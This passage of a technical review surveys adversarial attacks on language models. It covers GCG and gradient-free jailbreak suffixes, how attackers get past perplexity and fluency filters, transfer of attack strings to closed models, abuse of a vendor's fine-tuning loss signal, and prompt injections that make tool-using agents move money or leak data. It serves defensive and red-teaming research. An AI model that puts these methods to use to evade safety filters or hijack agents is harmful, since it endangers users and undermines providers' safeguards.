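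The threshold of 38,276 is not directly comparable to the 1,000 used with GPT-2. A model that uses only the previous token predicts even good prose badly, so ordinary text scores much higher. The limit still leaves an attacker considerable freedom. The eight probabilities in a window can have a product as low as about $10^{-36.7}$. If four of them are one in 1,000, the other four can average about one in 1.5 million. A string can therefore include some very rare token pairs if more common ones surround them.

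The budget is measured in floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computation. Counting queries would be unfair, because one attack may send the target a few prompts that a large language model used a lot of computation to write, while another sends thousands that took little computation to produce. As a rule of thumb, running a model takes about two operations per parameter for each token, so GCG's 256,000 evaluations of a seven-billion-parameter model, with 100 tokens of text each, take about $3.6\times10^{17}$ operations. Computing gradients and running any helper models add to this total.

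Unmodified GCG almost never got past the filter. Its ten reported success rates average 0.9%, although the paper prints the average as 0.09, apparently because of a misplaced decimal point. The comparison also includes a version of each attack adapted to the filter, which keeps only candidates the filter would accept. This adds little computation because checking a candidate only requires looking up a few counts.

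The adapted attacks worked again, though less often against modern safety-trained models than earlier papers had reported. GCG and a gradient-free random search, which both optimise tokens directly, clearly outperformed attacks in which a language model writes fluent prompts.

This ranking is surprising for a fluency filter, but the filter only requires a prompt's perplexity to stay below the threshold. Prompts written by a language model are usually far below it, which gives them no extra advantage. An optimiser can go right up to the threshold by using unusual combinations that lower the loss. The successful strings did rely on pairs that are rare in ordinary text, including some typical of Reddit posts or programming code.

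These strings may still look like nonsense to a person. A bigram filter only checks how likely each word is to follow the one before it, so a string can pass without being readable. The results show that token optimisation remains competitive when the provider must keep false alarms low, but they don't show that it would outperform other attacks under a filter that required coherent prose.

### Filters and tests since 2025

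Ordinary GCG is still easy to detect. *Can an Individual Manipulate the Collective Decisions of Multi-Agents?* (2025) measured perplexities between about 5.6 and 320 for plain AdvBench requests, and mostly above 6,000 for attack prompts built with GCG. Attack prompts built with a method that produces readable text scored between 12 and 270, within the range of the plain requests, so no perplexity threshold can separate the two.

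Low perplexity no longer requires a long search either. *Logit-Gap Steering* (2025) describes short universal suffixes with a median perplexity of 23, which is 1,000 to 10,000 times lower than that of GCG suffixes. It reports tests on 13 models behind a whole-prompt filter with a perplexity threshold of 1,000 and concludes that such a filter is not sufficient on its own. Scoring only the suffix might help, but a service that receives a jailbreak as one message has no marker showing where the suffix begins.

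Defenders have an advantage in filtering prompt injections because their software can identify which text came from outside. Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, calculated perplexity only on retrieved text such as an email. In one test with 20-token windows, the filter detected 81% of attacks that used random-looking tokens, with no false alarms on harmless emails. Accepting false alarms on 0.5% of emails raised detection to 90.5%. The filter adds almost no computation when the model already calculates the token probabilities it needs.

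The filter did little against attacks in natural language. When Shi and colleagues tested Gemini 2.0 with a threshold that allowed 1% false alarms, the best attack still succeeded more than 90% of the time, even though they had optimised it without the filter. Two of their three attacks produced ordinary sentences with no sudden rise in perplexity. They also warn that code, web addresses and mathematics tend to have high perplexity, so one window length and threshold may not suit every kind of document. The first test used emails as its harmless text, so its results may be too favourable for an assistant that reads technical files.

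*Token-Level Adversarial Prompt Detection Based on Perplexity Measures and Contextual Information* describes a method that is meant to reduce such errors by evaluating each token together with its neighbours. Optimised suffixes tend to be unbroken runs of surprising tokens, whereas a typo or an unusual name is often surrounded by predictable text. The method can also show which part of a prompt is suspicious. But it only works if the attack contains surprising tokens, so it has the same weakness against fluent text.

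*Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) ran a perplexity detector on 3,000 records of fluent jailbreaks at five thresholds. The detector flagged none of them as too improbable, although 346 were successful attacks. A separate rule about token ratios caught another 803. The audit concludes that the detector works as designed and that the mistake is relying on it against a kind of attack it was never meant to stop.

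The same happens with agents. In *Stop Fixating on Prompts* (2026), adding a perplexity filter changed an attack's success rates on two agents by at most about one percentage point. Without the filter, the rates ranged from 49% to 64%.

Many of these tests still compute perplexity with GPT-2, a model from 2019. *Diffusion LLMs as Targets and Adversaries* (2026) explains that researchers can't use a commercial model's own token probabilities because its provider does not release them. A provider could build a filter on its newest model, which would handle more languages and kinds of code and might raise fewer false alarms. This would not stop an attack whose text is ordinary, and a better language model would assign such text even lower perplexity.

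Filters that judge meaning work better against fluent attacks than perplexity filters do. *Diagnose Before You Refine* (2026) tested several jailbreak methods on Qwen2.5-7B with ten queries per request. A GPT-2 perplexity filter did not lower their success rates. When Llama Guard, Meta's model for classifying text as safe or unsafe, checked the prompts, the best attack still succeeded 47% of the time and the next best 33%. A filter on the replies cut every method's success rate to between 1% and 4%. The attacks were not adapted to these filters, so the last figures probably overstate how well the reply filter works.

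A filter on replies also removes the advantage of a readable suffix. In the *Logit-Gap Steering* tests, Llama Guard blocked 52% to 56% of the harmful replies whether the suffix was random, came from GCG or had low perplexity.

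## Transfer experiments and attacks on closed models

A perplexity filter only matters if the attacker's string would otherwise work on the target model. This is far from certain with a closed commercial model, because attackers usually rely on transfer. In 2023, Zou and colleagues reported that strings made on small open models worked on several leading commercial chatbots. If such strings transferred reliably in general, keeping a model's weights private would give little protection against gradient-based attacks.

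### The 2023 results

Zou and colleagues optimised two universal suffixes on two sizes of Vicuna, and a third on Vicuna together with Guanaco, another open chat model. They tested these suffixes on 388 harmful requests not used in the optimisation. The closed models in the table are now obsolete.

| Input | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1 | Claude 2 | PaLM 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request alone | 1.8% | 8.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
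| Request, asking for a reply that starts "Sure, here's" | 5.7% | 13.1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Suffix from Vicuna | 34.3% | 34.5% | 2.6% | 0% | 31.7% |
| Suffix from Vicuna and Guanaco | 47.4% | 29.1% | 37.6% | 1.8% | 36.1% |
| All three suffixes joined together | 79.6% | 24.2% | 38.4% | 1.3% | 14.4% |
| Success with any of these four suffixes | 86.6% | 46.9% | 47.9% | 2.1% | 66.0% |

The highest rates are in the bottom row, where the attacker may try up to four suffixes on each request. Even the row for Vicuna reports the better of two suffixes. For PaLM 2, Zou and colleagues sampled eight replies and counted a success if any was harmful. A single suffix tried once would therefore often do worse than the table suggests, but still far better on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 than the request alone.

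Joining the suffixes made the attack much more effective on GPT-3.5 but less effective on GPT-4, which more often responded to the long input by asking what the user meant. After one researcher spent up to 30 seconds rewording each request that still failed on GPT-3.5, nearly all of them worked.

The differences between the closed models may have more to do with their similarity to Vicuna than with how safe each model was. Vicuna's developers had trained it on ChatGPT's replies, so it was partly an imitation of GPT-3.5. In image recognition, attacks transfer especially well between a model and its imitation. Zou and colleagues suggested testing this explanation by training similar imitations of Claude and GPT-4. They also reported that suffixes optimised on models fine-tuned on Claude's outputs had the highest average success across a group of closed models. That average doesn't show whether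 the suffixes did better on Claude itself, as they should if the explanation is right.

Claude's web interface also seemed to block some requests before the model read them. Zou and colleagues had to prime Claude 2 with a hand-written exchange to get the harmful answer they chose as an example. They notified OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic before publication and expected their examples to stop working.

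### Replies and later measurements

*Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, a reply from 2024, used "trigger" to mean an adversarial string. The published version, *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models* (Meade, Patel and Reddy, 2025), is more cautious. It tested transfer among 13 open models and found it poor and inconsistent.

They also found a large difference between two kinds of safety training. Models trained with preference optimisation, which uses comparisons between better and worse answers, were extremely hard to jailbreak, even with strings optimised on them directly. Models that were only fine-tuned on example answers refused many harmful requests but were easily jailbroken by adversarial strings, most of which also worked on new requests from five different domains.

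Vicuna and Guanaco belong to the second group, so breaking them is weak evidence about better-trained models. But the kind of training can't fully explain how vulnerable a model is. OpenAI trained GPT-3.5 on human preferences, and it was still the easiest of the closed models to attack in 2023. Meta also trained Llama-2-Chat on human preferences, and Zou and colleagues still found an effective universal suffix for it.

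Two studies from 2026 report very different transfer rates. In *AnchorRep*, Wertheizer, Himelstein and colleagues (2026) ran GCG on 100 requests for each of 20 open models, producing 2,000 attack prompts. These prompts succeeded 36% of the time on Mistral, but only 1% to 3% of the time on Llama 3, Vicuna, Qwen 1.5 and Phi-3. The low rates may be partly because the prompts were weak even on the models they were made for. In a smaller test with five models, prompts succeeded 8.4% of the time on the model they were made for and 4.5% of the time on the others.

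In *Breadth Beats Depth*, Xiao, Wei and colleagues (2026) measured much higher rates. They optimised a universal 20-token suffix on Llama-2-Chat using 20 requests, then tested it on 200 requests from HarmBench. The table gives averages over three runs for ordinary GCG and for a version that replaces one long search with several short ones.

| Model | One long search | Several short searches |
|---|---|---|
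| Llama-2-Chat (used for the search) | 43.7% | 78.7% |
| Mistral | 79.0% | 93.2% |
| Vicuna | 73.8% | 75.0% |
| Qwen2 | 72.2% | 86.0% |
| Yi-1.5 | 49.8% | 82.2% |
| Gemma | 5.8% | 7.2% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 43.3% | 80.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 44.8% | 56.7% |

The ordinary GCG suffixes worked better on four other open models than on the one they were optimized on, but they almost never worked on Gemma. Much of the result must therefore depend on how firmly each target refuses. Some successes on easy targets may also have come from requests that the model would have answered without a suffix.

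Xiao and colleagues' suffixes worked on Vicuna 74% of the time, compared with about 3% for Wertheizer and colleagues' strings. The most likely reason is that each of Xiao and colleagues' suffixes was optimised on 20 requests at once, while the other strings were each optimised on only one. Optimising on many requests probably favours strings that weaken refusals in general. The studies also judged replies differently, and Wertheizer and colleagues checked their counts by hand.

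The results for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite show that attacks still transferred to closed models after 2023. But Flash-Lite was a small, cheap model when Google released it in 2025, and GPT-3.5 Turbo is older still, so these results give little evidence about the strongest models of late 2026. Tests of transfer to newer models such as GPT-5 have used injections against agents.

### What predicts transfer

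Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, examined models' internal computations to explain transfer. A model computes a vector of numbers at each position in a request. The difference between the average vectors for harmful and harmless requests gives a "refusal direction". The further a request's vector lies along that direction, the more likely the model is to refuse.

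Let $h(x)$ be the vector for request $x$, let $\Delta$ be the change in it when the attacker adds a suffix, and let $r$ be a vector of length one in the refusal direction. In a simple form, the three properties that Ball and colleagues found to correlate strongly with transfer are:

- how strongly the request alone activates refusal, $r\cdot h(x)$;
- how far the suffix pushes the model away from refusal, $-\,r\cdot\Delta$;
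- how much the suffix changes the vector in other directions, $\lVert\Delta-(r\cdot\Delta)\,r\rVert$.

Ball and colleagues found that similarity in meaning between the old and new requests only weakly predicted whether a suffix would transfer. A suffix optimised on a request about hacking may therefore work better on a mildly objectionable request about something else than on another hacking request that the model refuses firmly. They also used their findings to make attacks more successful, which is better evidence than correlation alone. An attacker can measure the properties that predict transfer on an open model, but has to guess them on a closed one.

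Similarity between models predicts better transfer only within a model family. Wertheizer and colleagues measured whether pairs of models arrange the same harmful requests in a similar way internally. Within a family, such as the Llama models, more similar pairs had much higher transfer, with a rank correlation of 0.91. Between families the correlation was −0.34, so more similar pairs had, if anything, lower transfer. The researchers nevertheless describe shared internal structure as the likely cause of transfer between models in general, which the between-family result doesn't support.

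### Can a string be optimised too much?

In one of Zou and colleagues' runs, success on closed models rose during the first half of the search and then fell, while the loss on the open models kept improving slightly. The later steps seem to have overfit to details of the open models that the closed ones did not share.

Wertheizer and colleagues found a similar pattern when they tried strings on new requests. They took 15 strings made on five different models and tested each on 29 requests it had not been optimised for, always with Mistral as the target. Strings with a final loss of at least 1.5 succeeded 71% of the time, compared with 46% for strings with a lower loss.

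The comparison is weaker than it looks because the overall success rate of 51% implies that only three of the 15 strings were in the high-loss group. One of these succeeded 93% of the time, so the other two averaged about 60%. The losses also came from different models and different target outputs, so a higher loss may indicate a harder target rather than a less thorough search.

A second experiment directly varied the number of search steps. On Mistral, strings from ten steps of GCG succeeded on new requests 30% of the time and strings from 500 steps 36% of the time, a difference of about five successes in 80 attempts. The evidence is stronger that most of the effect on Mistral appears within the first ten steps. Some of that effect may not come from the search, because Mistral refuses less firmly than the other models. On Llama 3 and Vicuna, strings transferred to new requests less than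 1% of the time.

Xiao and colleagues' results suggest that the problem comes from running a single long search rather than from optimising thoroughly. Their method runs ten searches of 30 steps, picks the four most promising strings, and continues each for 50 more steps, for a total of 500, the same as the ordinary search. The choice between strings depends on both the average loss and the requests on which each string does worst. The resulting suffixes did better on every model in the table, including the one used for the search, so they were not weaker strings that happened to transfer well.

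The choice of target output matters too, since Yang and colleagues' less constrained targets also improved transfer.

### From a small model to a larger relative

Optimising on a small model takes little compute, so an attacker would like the resulting string to work on a larger model of the same family. In the ETH Zürich bachelor's thesis *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation*, Akar (2026) tested such transfer with a variant of GCG. Adding a suitable vector to a model's internal state can make it less likely to refuse. Akar searches for a universal suffix that produces nearly the same internal state, so that the attacker needs access to the model's internals only during the search.

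The first figure in each table cell comes from a test with 22 requests and the second from a test with 20. The tests on related models use the same requests as the optimisation, which should make transfer easier.

| Suffix made on | New requests, same model | Similar-sized or smaller relative | Larger relative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, 2B | 32%, 30% | 9%, 5% | 0%, 10% |
| Qwen3, 1.7B | 59%, 45% | 32%, 40% | 9%, 25% |
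| Llama 3.2, 3B | 36%, 60% | 5%, 10% | – |

A suffix made on the two-billion-parameter (2B) Gemma model failed on all 22 requests when tested on the nine-billion-parameter Gemma model in the first test. With so few requests, this result is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 13%, but the other results for Gemma and Llama are nearly as poor. Without any suffix, the four main models in the thesis gave harmful answers to between 5% and 14% of the 22 requests, so several of the transfer rates may reflect no effect from the suffix.

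The same method gave very different results when the goal was harmless. Akar optimised a suffix on the small Gemma model to make it answer English questions in German. The suffix worked on 90% of the questions used in the search, but on only 5% of them with the larger model. When another language model rewrote the suffix as readable text halfway through the search, the final suffix made the larger model answer new questions in German 100% of the time.

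Rewriting did not help the suffixes meant to stop refusals, which succeeded between 0% and 10% of the time on the larger Gemma. The difference makes sense if readable text transfers because of its meaning. Any capable model understands and accepts an instruction to answer in German, but a model trained to refuse will not stop just because the user asks. Zou and colleagues noticed that suffixes optimised on several models and requests tended to contain recognisable fragments of instructions. Suffixes may therefore transfer between unrelated models partly because they contain garbled instructions that the models can still understand.

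### Customised copies of open models

Many firms fine-tune an open model and keep the new weights private. An attacker can still download the original and optimise a string on it. Whether the string also works on the firm's version depends on what the fine-tuning changed.

A small amount of fine-tuning can stop transfer almost completely if the developer designs it for that purpose. Wertheizer and colleagues trained small add-ons for five models, which took 15 to 30 minutes each on one GPU. The training pushed each model's internal vectors for harmful requests away from those of another model, while keeping its behaviour on ordinary text nearly the same. It used 30 harmful requests and no adversarial strings. Transfer to Mistral fell from 36% to about 1%, and transfer to Vicuna and Phi-3 fell to zero from already low rates of 3% and 1%.

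The fine-tuned models were much less secure against an attacker who had their weights. Strings optimised directly on the fine-tuned Mistral succeeded 40% of the time, down from 76% on the original, and on Vicuna the rate fell only from 86% to 54%. So this kind of protection depends heavily on keeping the modified weights private. Three of the five models also refused a few more harmless requests than before fine-tuning.

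Du, Fang and colleagues (2026) use fine-tuning to disrupt the attacker's search in *TrapSuffix*. They choose "trap" tokens and train the model so that suffixes containing them look promising to an optimiser but do not lead to a harmful answer. The search then tends to get stuck on these tokens. If an attack does succeed, the tokens often remain in the suffix and help the defender trace it. Du and colleagues report an average attack success rate below 0.01% across several attacks, with the correct trace found 87.9% of the time. The change adds about 16 megabytes to the model's memory use and doesn't slow it down.

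A firm should not expect the same protection from ordinary customisation, such as training a model on its product manuals. Vicuna and Guanaco are fine-tuned versions of Meta's original LLaMA, and strings that Zou and colleagues optimised on Vicuna also worked on Guanaco. Fine-tuning can even remove a model's refusals, as Jain and colleagues pointed out. The sensible test for a firm is to optimise strings on the public model and try them on its own version.

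Defending against prompt injection may also require different training. Both defences work by changing how a model responds to harmful requests. An injection can ask for something that looks harmless, such as forwarding an email, and these results don't show that the defences would stop it.

### Search without gradients

An attacker who can see the probabilities a model assigns to its output tokens can try token replacements at random instead of using gradients to shortlist them. *Jailbreaking LLMs Without Gradients or Priors* (Nurlanov, Schmidt and Bernard, 2026) describes one such attack, RAILS. At each step, RAILS randomly changes tokens in the current suffix to create a batch of candidates, measures the loss of each, and continues from the best one.

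The loss adds a penalty when the model's most probable reply differs from the target. The search therefore gains little from improving later tokens until the first token of the reply is correct.

RAILS also stores every candidate it tests. At the end of the search, it picks 100, half for their low loss and half from different stages of the search. It tries these on the open model, and a classifier checks whether the replies are harmful. The attacker then sends up to 20 of the successful strings to the target model. This selection corrects for the weakness of the agreeable opening as an optimization objective.

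The selection step mattered more than the gradient. On Llama-2-Chat, with about 250,000 evaluations each, GCG succeeded 45% of the time and the basic random search 42%. RAILS, which uses the selection step and the new loss, reached 78% with one final attempt and 80% with several. GCG might improve just as much if it used the same selection step.

Working without gradients also helps when the attacker optimises on several models. Gradients give a score for each token in one model's vocabulary, so they are difficult to combine across models with different vocabularies. RAILS needs only the loss, so each model can split the candidate text into tokens in its own way. Nurlanov and colleagues optimised strings on groups of open models and sent them to three closed ones. They compared the results with published rates for GCG and for TAP, an attack in which a language model writes and revises the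 prompts.

| Closed model | GCG | TAP | RAILS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Pro 1.5 | 12.5% | 40.0% | 51.2% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 19.5% | – | 22.0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 53.5% | 60.0% | 82.9% |

RAILS had up to 20 attempts per request, so these figures don't show how well a single string would do. Its percentages are all consistent with a test set of 41 requests. If so, RAILS succeeded on nine requests to GPT-4 Turbo, about one more than GCG. Nurlanov and colleagues attribute much of the transfer to using models with different vocabularies, because adding Llama 3 to the group raised success on GPT-4 Turbo from 12.2% to 22.0%. On 41 requests, that would be an increase from five to nine, and adding another model could have helped for reasons unrelated to vocabulary.

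The full search for one string used 600 steps with 1,024 candidates each, or about 614,000 evaluations per model, which is more than twice the usual number for GCG. The attacker can run this search on their own hardware, where the owner of the closed model can't see it. The attacker then makes only a small number of attempts on the closed model, but a service that limits repeated suspicious requests could still interrupt them.

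In these tests, suffixes of 5 to 20 tokens transferred best to GPT-3.5 and Gemini, although suffixes of 40 to 60 tokens worked best on the open model. A length limit may therefore barely hinder an attacker who relies on transfer.

### A vendor's own training service as a guide

Running RAILS directly on a closed model would require output probabilities that most vendors no longer provide in full. OpenAI, for example, returned them only for the 20 most likely tokens, and some vendors returned none. Labunets, Pandya and colleagues (2025) found in *Fun-tuning* that Google provided similar information through another service.

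Google let customers fine-tune its Gemini models on their own examples. During training, the service reported a loss, which measured how far the model's output was from the output in the examples. If the examples contained the attacker's string and target output, this loss approximated the token-forcing loss. The reported values were noisy and came back in shuffled order, but Labunets and colleagues showed that an attacker could still use them to guide a search without access to the model's weights or gradients.

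They used the signal to create prompt injections, which they consider a more realistic threat than jailbreaks. In a standard set of injection tests, the attacks succeeded 65% to 82% of the time, depending on the Gemini model. Strings made for one Gemini model also worked fairly well on others.

These results are more relevant to a real attacker than most white-box results, because the tests included several practical constraints. Each injection combined a readable instruction with 40 optimised tokens. Nearly all were shorter than 100 tokens, and none was longer than 500 characters. Injections placed in program code had to fit in a single comment line to keep the code valid. Gemini also had to produce only the output the attacker wanted, which excluded replies that obeyed the instruction but told the user that a comment in the code had overridden the normal result.

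Labunets and colleagues reported the problem to Google on 18 November 2024. The attack remained possible until early April 2025, when Google limited the training settings so that customers could no longer match the numbers it reported to individual inputs. According to Labunets and colleagues, other vendors' services gave customers similar control over training. Restricting that control also hurts honest customers, who need detailed feedback to tell whether their training is working.

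## Trials against agents that use tools

An attack on an agent faces nearly every practical constraint at once. Suppose an attacker wants a company's email assistant to forward a private file. The attacker can write one email but can't see the messages that will surround it. Software copies the email into a structured format such as JSON before the model reads it, and the adversarial string must still split into the tokens the attacker optimised. Whether the user asked for a summary, a reply or a calendar entry, the model must then call the right tool, in a format the software accepts, with the right file and address. The attack fails if the model asks the user a question first or gets one character of the address wrong.

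Most agents work in a loop. The model receives the user's task and a description of each tool, writes a tool call, reads the result and decides what to do next. Some of the attacker's goals take several calls, so the model has to stay on the attacker's task for several turns.

Methods built for jailbreaks are poorly suited to attacking agents that use tools. Chen, Zhang and Tramèr (2026) point out in *Learning to Inject* that GCG can measure small steps towards an agreeable opening, but that an agent more willing to comply does not necessarily make the right tool call with the right arguments. Success at making the call is a yes-or-no result, and almost every random string fails, so a search that uses only this result cannot tell which failed strings came closer to working.

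### AgentDojo

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduced a test environment that later studies have adopted. It simulates an office workspace, the messaging service Slack, a travel agency and an online bank, with about 70 tools in total. The user tasks include paying a bill and counting the day's appointments, while the attacker's goals include sending money to an outside account and leaking a security code. The first version combined tasks and goals into 629 test cases, and later versions have more than 900.

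Each environment has places where an outsider could plausibly write text, such as the body of an email. The framework also records which tool calls each user task requires, which helps researchers put the injection where the agent will read it. The test therefore omits the real attacker's risk that the agent may never open the email.

Code then checks the state of the environment, for example whether the money moved. Debenedetti and colleagues did not use a language model as the judge, because an injection that fooled the agent might fool the judge too.

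Debenedetti and colleagues wrote their own injections by hand. The best one told GPT-4o to do the attacker's task before the user's and succeeded in about 46% of cases. Using the correct names of the user and the model raised this to 48%, but a wrong guess at either name roughly halved the success rate. One goal required the agent to book the most expensive hotel in Paris and email out the user's personal details. The agent never did both, though it often did one. Debenedetti and colleagues did not limit the length or format of injections in these tests, but they suggested adding limits to represent real attackers better.

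### GCG against a model that writes injections

In *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026) ran GCG in AgentDojo. They chose five user tasks and four attacker goals in each environment and combined them into 80 task pairs in total. The targets were GPT-5 and two open models with four billion parameters each, Qwen3-4B and Gemma 3 4B.

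The attacker's goal is written in plain words in the middle of the injection, with 15 optimised tokens before it and 15 after. GCG therefore only has to make the model follow that instruction, without encoding an email address or a file number in gibberish. The search ran for 800 steps with 256 candidates per step, or 204,800 evaluations per string on one task pair, somewhat fewer than in Zou and colleagues' original setup.

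To help the string survive processing, Hofer and colleagues allowed only printable ASCII characters and discarded candidates whose tokens changed when converted to text and back. Their formula suggests that this check covered only the optimised tokens. If so, it could have missed cases where those tokens merged with the neighbouring text, the error that *AdversariaLLM* found in older GCG code.

They compared GCG with TAP, in which GPT-5 wrote each injection and revised it after seeing the agent's response and tool calls. GPT-5-mini scored the attempts, and the search dropped the weaker ones. With these settings, each search tried at most about a hundred candidates.

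Both methods also had a universal version, which produced text to put around any goal. Hofer and colleagues optimised this text on 18 task pairs from three of the environments and left out the travel agency. They ran every search four times and tested each resulting injection six times.

| Attack | Success on Qwen3-4B | Success on GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| GCG, one string per task pair | 23.0% | under 1% |
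| GCG, universal | 24.1% | under 1% |
| TAP, one text per task pair | 44.6% | 4.5% |
| TAP, universal | 45.2% | 4.7% |
| TAP with GPT-5-mini as writer, one text per task pair | 36.6% | 2.8% |
| TAP with GPT-5-mini as writer, universal | 10.7% | 0.4% |

The GCG figures for GPT-5 come from strings optimised on the open models. TAP has no result for Gemma because Hofer and colleagues found no software that could serve that model with tool calls. Gemma resisted GCG better than Qwen, but it was also worse at the users' tasks, so it may just have been less able to carry out the attacker's tasks.

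Part of GCG's success comes from the plain-language goal. On Qwen, the goal alone succeeded about 25% of the time in the Slack environment, about 20% in the banking environment and almost never in the other two, for an average of roughly 11%. Adding the optimised tokens about doubled the average.

The gap between 24% and 45% is not a clean comparison of gradients with plain language. TAP used GPT-5 to write its text, and its universal version did much worse than GCG when the weaker GPT-5-mini was the writer. TAP could also write up to 1,000 characters for a single task pair, while GCG controlled only 30 tokens besides the goal. Length limits can matter a great deal to attacks written in ordinary language. *Subverting Tool Arguments* (Dai, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports that capping the length of tool descriptions cut one existing attack's success from 81.2% to 31%, and that OpenAI rejects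 descriptions of more than 1,024 characters.

TAP was also faster. On one data-centre GPU, a search for a single task pair took about 0.6 hours with TAP and 1.5 hours with GCG. A search for a universal injection took 2.4 hours with TAP and 21.9 hours with GCG, because GCG had to evaluate candidates on all 18 training pairs. These times exclude what an attacker would pay to use GPT-5 as a writer. At 1.5 hours each, four GCG searches for each of the 80 pairs take about 480 GPU hours per model, which helps explain why the study used small models and a single budget.

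TAP might have done even better with a more accurate judge. The judge, GPT-5-mini, caught every successful attack, but only 52.3% of the attacks it labeled successful on Qwen had worked, and only 29.4% on GPT-5. Its overall accuracy was 53.1% on Qwen and 85.9% on GPT-5, where it was higher mainly because most attacks failed and the judge labeled them correctly. These errors don't inflate the success rates in the table, which come from AgentDojo's own checks, but they could make the search stop early on an injection that didn't work.

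The judge scored only the agent's first response and gave high scores when that response stated an intention to help. Many of its false alarms may therefore be cases where the agent agreed to the attacker's task but then failed to complete it.

### What worked on GPT-5

GPT-5 usually ignored false claims of authority, such as a fake system alert, but these often worked on Qwen at the first attempt. GPT-5 also tended to ask the user for more details, even when the injection included an instruction not to. Asking is enough to stop most attacks, because it gives the user a chance to notice them.

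The injections that succeeded looked like content the task called for. One was written as payment details on a bill the user had asked the agent to process. GPT-5's response flagged the account number as odd and included a request for confirmation, but its plan still used the attacker's details. Another injection presented the attacker's action as a prerequisite for the user's task. A search that changes one token at a time is unlikely to produce a plausible bill.

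An attack with a low average success rate can still succeed at least once on many task pairs. Universal TAP succeeded in 4.7% of runs on GPT-5, but its Success@4 was 30%, or 24 of the 80 task pairs. At an average rate of 4.7%, four single runs per pair could succeed on at most 19% of pairs. Success@4 must therefore count an attempt as successful if any of several test runs worked, which gives the attacker up to 24 chances per pair. TAP with one text per task pair had almost the same average but succeeded on only about 14% of pairs.

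Universal TAP never succeeded on GPT-5 in the travel environment, which was not used during optimisation. On Qwen, its success rate fell very little there. Universal GCG's success rate on Qwen fell more when the environment was new, so its strings seem to have depended more on the surrounding text.

### Gradients and target outputs

Hofer and colleagues also tested whether the gradient helped. They replaced the gradient's shortlist with random token proposals and left the rest of GCG unchanged, so the search still kept the candidate with the lowest loss. In the Slack and workspace environments, random proposals succeeded about 33% of the time and gradient-guided ones about 25%. The difference is too uncertain to show that random search is better, but the results give no evidence that gradients helped. Nurlanov and colleagues found similar results for jailbreaks.

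The choice of target output mattered more. The obvious target, the JSON tool call itself, is long. Even a simple email needs a function name, a recipient, a subject and a body, and a misplaced quotation mark can make the call invalid. Cherepanova and Zou's 20-token strings rarely made a model produce an exact target of more than 22 tokens.

Hofer and colleagues instead aimed for a sentence in which the agent confirms that it will do what the attacker wants. If $s$ is that sentence and $c$ the tool call, the chance that the agent writes one after the other is

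$$p(s,c\mid x)=p(s\mid x)\,p(c\mid x,s).$$

GCG optimizes only the first factor. The second depends on the agent, which can write a valid call and already has the tool's description and the attacker's goal in its input. The method resembles targeting an agreeable opening in a jailbreak, and it can fail in the same way if the agent agrees and then does something else.

In a smaller test on Qwen, the confirmation target succeeded about 13% of the time and the JSON target about 5%. They succeeded at least once on about 35% and 30% of task pairs, respectively, so the JSON target yielded a working string for nearly as many pairs, but its strings worked less reliably.

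The position of the adversarial tokens also mattered. With the same 30 tokens in the workspace environment, GCG succeeded about 14% of the time when half were on each side of the goal, 8% when all were in front of it and 3% when all were behind it. The last placement, a suffix, is the standard choice for jailbreaks. But the environment has only 20 task pairs, and the shares of pairs with any success (35%, 20% and 10%) would correspond to seven, four and two pairs.

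### Transfer between models

Hofer and colleagues took strings optimised on Qwen3-4B and tested them unchanged on seven other models. They used 20 task pairs for which the search had found a string that worked on Qwen3-4B at least some of the time.

| Model | One string per task pair | Universal string |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (used for the search) | 61.3% | 47.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 24.7% | 36.0% |
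| Qwen3-235B | 24.4% | 29.6% |
| Qwen3-235B, with extended reasoning | 21.7% | 22.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.9% | 7.7% |
| GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | under 2% | under 2% |

The selection makes these rates higher than they would be on all 80 pairs, but a real attacker can make a similar selection by testing strings on an open model and discarding the ones that fail.

Within the Qwen family, attacks transferred well even to a model almost 60 times as large. In Akar's jailbreak results, by contrast, suffixes from a small model usually did poorly on larger models in the same family. One likely reason for the difference is that the plain-language goal transfers by itself, since any model that can use tools can interpret it. The universal strings also lost a smaller share of their success than the strings made for one task pair, perhaps because they could not depend on the details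 of one situation.

Transfer almost disappeared between model families. The exception was the universal string on Gemini 2.5 Flash, but its 7.7% success rate is still poor for an attacker. Chen and colleagues tested hand-written injections against the same model on all of AgentDojo. A bare instruction succeeded 0.5% of the time and the best template 23.6%. The task sets differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that an attacker without access to Gemini's weights would do better to write an injection by hand than to optimise one on Qwen.

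Chen and colleagues' own attack did better still. They used reinforcement learning to train a small language model to write suffixes, and a second model judged whether each new suffix looked more promising than the best so far. These comparisons guided the search before any suffix had succeeded. The attack reached a success rate of 58% on Gemini 2.5 Flash and 11.5% on GPT-5-nano, where no template got above 1.6%. It was allowed up to 260 trial runs per task pair on the agent under attack. A real attacker could build a similar agent around the same commercial model and practise on that, but would have to guess the user's task.

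Optimised text can also transfer between model families when the attack has an easier goal. Shi, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Injection Attack to Tool Selection in LLM Agents*, wrote descriptions for a malicious tool so that an agent would choose it over legitimate ones. They optimised the descriptions with gradients, using Llama 3 8B in place of the agent's model. On one dataset, GPT-4o chose the malicious tool 92% of the time and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 93%. On a second dataset, the rates were 84% and 88%.

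Here the model only had to output the name of one tool from a short list. The search started from natural sentences and penalised improbable text, and a tool's description is supposed to influence which tool the model chooses. When a language model wrote the descriptions instead, success on these two models was about the same or slightly higher, so the attacks probably succeeded mainly because of what the descriptions meant.

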